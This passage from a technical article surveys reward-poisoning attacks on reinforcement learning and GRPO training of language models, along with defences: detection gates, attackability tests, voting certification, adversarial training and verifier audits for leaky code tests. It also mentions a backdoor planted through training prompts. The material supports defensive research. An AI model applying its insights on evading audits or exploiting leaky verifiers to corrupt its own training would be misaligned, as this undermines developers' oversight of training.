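These bounds limit the size of each change to a reward, whereas a gate limits the number of poisoned batches that get through. The share of poisoned batches can be roughly converted into a change in reward if the false rewards are spread evenly and the learner averages over many of them. With rewards between 0 and 1, a poisoned share of 4.8% shifts the average reward by at most 0.048, which is just inside the example's safe range. If the gate caught 75% of poisoned batches instead of 80%, the share would rise to 5.9% and the maximum shift would be outside that range. An attacker who concentrates on one state can raise the share there far above the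 average, so the shift has to stay within the safe range for each state and action separately.

A range check alone does not make the learner safe. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap in long-run value is at most 1/(1 − γ), so the safe limit on Δ is at most 0.5. Flipping a reward from 0 to 1 changes it by 1, which exceeds that limit but still passes the range check. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good actions beat bad ones by a wide margin, which raises the limit, but not above 0.5 on this scale.

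They also found that an attack that follows a fixed rule may need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of states, while one that adapts to the learner's current estimates needs only polynomially many, provided that it targets few states and can make larger changes. A gate tested only against fixed attacks may therefore have less time to react to an adaptive attack than it had in testing.

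### Some environments resist poisoning

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* gives a test that separates attackable from robust cases in linear Markov decision processes. In these environments, a list of features describes each state-action pair, and the reward and the probability of each next state are linear in those features. The attacker wants to make the learner follow a target policy in all but a vanishing share of T episodes, with a total change to the rewards that grows more slowly than T.

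The test looks for a false set of reward parameters that meets these conditions:

- In every state that the target policy visits, the target action has a long-run value at least ε higher than any other action.
- The rewards of the target actions stay as they were.
- The parameters stay within the normal size limit.

It then finds the largest possible ε. If that is above zero, the attacker can succeed against any learner whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero. If it is zero or less, the case is robust even for some standard learners with no defence.

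The second condition limits how much the attacker has to change. Once the learner follows the target policy, the attacker alters rewards only when the learner deviates from that policy.

An attack can be impossible because actions share features. Suppose, in a problem with one decision, the features of the target action are the average of the features of two other actions. Its reward must then be the average of theirs, which cannot be higher than both, so no false parameters can make the target action the best. If every action has its own feature, the attacker can lower one reward without affecting the others. In that setting, if the limit applies to each reward change instead of to the parameters, the test reproduces the threshold above which the attacks of Zhang and colleagues succeed.

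The researchers tried the test on three control tasks: a simulated cheetah, a car on a hill and a pendulum. These tasks are not linear, so the researchers trained a model to produce approximate linear features. The attack reached its goal in 97% to 100% of the versions that the test classified as attackable, and failed in 88% to 93% of those it classified as robust. However, the test could classify the same task either way depending on the features that the training run produced, and the paper gives no guarantee for the original task. The features inside a language model also change during training, so the test cannot yet certify a GRPO pipeline.

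Whether a case is robust or attackable affects when a gate can detect the attack. In a robust case, the attacker has to keep changing rewards at a steady rate, which gives cumulative tests and random re-grading time to find the changes. In an attackable case, false rewards become rarer as the attack succeeds. An audit late in training may find almost nothing because the policy already does what the attacker wanted. The developer should therefore check early batches at least as thoroughly as late ones, and keep the early ones for later investigation.

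### Limiting harm without flagging data

Some learning methods limit the harm from false rewards without identifying which rewards are false, so they can complement a gate when there is too little poisoning for the gate to detect.

*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* exploits its assumption that the attacker changes as little as possible. Whenever he has to make an alternative to his target policy look worse, he stops as soon as it is a chosen margin ε† below the target. Alternatives that sit at exactly that distance are therefore suspicious, because their true value may be higher. The defence works as follows:

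1. Find the best policy under the logged rewards. If an attacker has poisoned them, this is his target.
2. Change the target policy's action in one state at a time, and mark each change that lowers the score by exactly ε†.
3. Choose the policy with the highest logged score that also satisfies (ψ_m − ψ_target) · ψ ≥ 0 for every marked change m.

Here ψ lists how often the chosen policy takes each action in each state, and ψ_m and ψ_target do the same for a marked alternative and the target. The paper proves that the true rewards equal the logged ones plus a non-negative multiple of ψ_m − ψ_target for each marked change. The condition in step 3 means that these additions cannot lower the chosen policy's score, so its true score is at least as high as its logged score.

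The defence guarantees a minimum score, which may be well below the best possible. In an example with four states, it scored 0.03 under the true rewards, whereas the best policy scored 0.34. The defence also needs a good upper estimate of ε†. If the estimate is too low, the defence returns the policy the attacker wanted. If it is too high and nobody has tampered with the rewards, the defence may give up the best policy unnecessarily. The experiments used worlds with at most 18 states and known transitions. The defence was less effective when random noise was added after the attack.

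For a fixed data set, a developer can also use voting to certify that a limited number of false rewards cannot change a decision. The developer divides the records into separate parts, trains one policy on each and lets the policies vote on every action. Each false reward is in only one part, so it can change only one vote. If the leading action has 60 votes and the runner-up has 35, twelve false rewards cannot change the result, because the worst outcome is 48 to 47. However, each policy learns from less data, and training many copies of a large language model would be very expensive. The guarantee fails if the policies share rollouts generated by a poisoned model, since one false reward could then affect every vote.

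A third approach trains the learner to cope with corrupted rewards. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) used a transformer that chooses each action from the history of its own actions and rewards, without changing its parameters. During training, they paired it with attackers that learned to corrupt its rewards, and taught it to predict the best action from the corrupted history.

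The main test was a bandit problem with five arms and 500 steps, in which the attacker corrupted 40% of the rewards. The table shows regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. In the first column, each method faces attackers trained against that method.

| Method | Trained attack | Random attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with adversarial training | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
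| Same transformer without it | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| UCB variant designed for corrupted rewards | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

Adversarial training protects strongly against trained attackers but not against random corruption, where the adversarially trained model did slightly worse than the other methods. The protection also depends on the kind of attacker used in training. A model trained against fixed attacks had a regret of 88.1 when an attacker could react to its behaviour, compared with 37.1 for a model trained against such attackers. The second model did worse on clean rewards as a result, with a regret of 21.3. In a small navigation task, adversarial training reduced the reward earned when there was no attack by about 13%.

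Sasnauskas and colleagues give no complete theoretical guarantee, and their training needs clean environments and an oracle that supplies the best actions. Replacing 30% of those actions with the second-best ones raised the regret under attack from 24.2 to 41.2. The results show that a learner can discount false rewards without identifying them if it has prior experience of similar tasks and attacks. They do not show that GRPO could learn safely from poisoned rewards, because the attacker corrupts rewards only after training.

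### When the reference is already wrong

A gate that learns what is normal from the first batches of a run will accept whatever poison those batches contain. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied an accidental version of this problem, in which test suites accept the same wrong programs every time. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

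Zhang trained a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark, using GRPO for 400 steps. Five runs used the original tests, about three per task, and five used a separate set of about 105 extra tests per task. Everything else was the same. A rewarded false positive was an answer that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones.

With the original tests, false positives made up 14.5% of rewarded answers in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, so a gate that used the early batches as its reference would have detected nothing unusual. But in 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing answer, every passing answer was a false positive, so the updates from those groups reinforced only programs that failed the extra tests.

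A wrong reference can also make the gate reject corrected rewards. Training rewards were 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests than with the extra ones. If a developer replaced the tests midway through training and the average reward fell by that much, a batch of 1,024 rewards like the one in the earlier example would be more than five standard errors below the reference. A gate that checks for falls as well as rises would then skip the corrected batches.

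The false positives did little measurable harm. The models trained with the extra tests did only 0.20 percentage points better on held-out tasks, and the study ruled out a difference of more than 0.75 points at the 95% level. An exploratory analysis of the held-out tasks with leaky tests found a gap of 1.60 points, but this depended heavily on five tasks and did not replicate cleanly in two other model families.

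This result is much milder than the collapse in the digit task, although each verifier's errors stayed the same throughout training. In the digit task, copying the hint worked on every prompt, and the model had learned to produce such answers before GRPO began. Zhang found no comparable shortcut. The wrong programs were varied, and the untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. An attacker who writes a false answer key can choose errors that share a pattern, so the small loss in this study is weak evidence that poisoning from the start would be harmless. The study also covers only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short training runs.

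The remedy is to check the verifier before using its rewards as a reference. Zhang sampled 16 answers per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the extra tests. This audit predicted where false positives would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On tasks marked as leaky in the audit, 45.9% of rewarded answers were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others.

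The audit is less reliable on hard tasks because few answers pass. For one task, the audit found no false positives among four passing answers, but more than half of the answers rewarded during training were false positives. Finding none in four is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to 60%. A developer could sample more answers for such tasks and repeat the audit as the policy improves.

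The stronger tests need checking too. When Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded false positives under written rules, only 47.57% were confirmed as wrong programs (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). Many of the rest came from faults in the extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. A gate that skipped a batch after a single failure on the extra tests would often have done so for one of these reasons. The pipeline should establish why the stronger verifier disagreed before it counts a reward as false.

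### When every reward is correct

The backdoor attack by Guo and colleagues, described earlier, poisoned the training prompts, so neither re-grading with the same rule nor a perfect copy of the answer key would help. The developer has to control who can add training prompts and review what behavior the reward rule encourages on those prompts. The finished model also needs safety tests that are separate from the training rewards.
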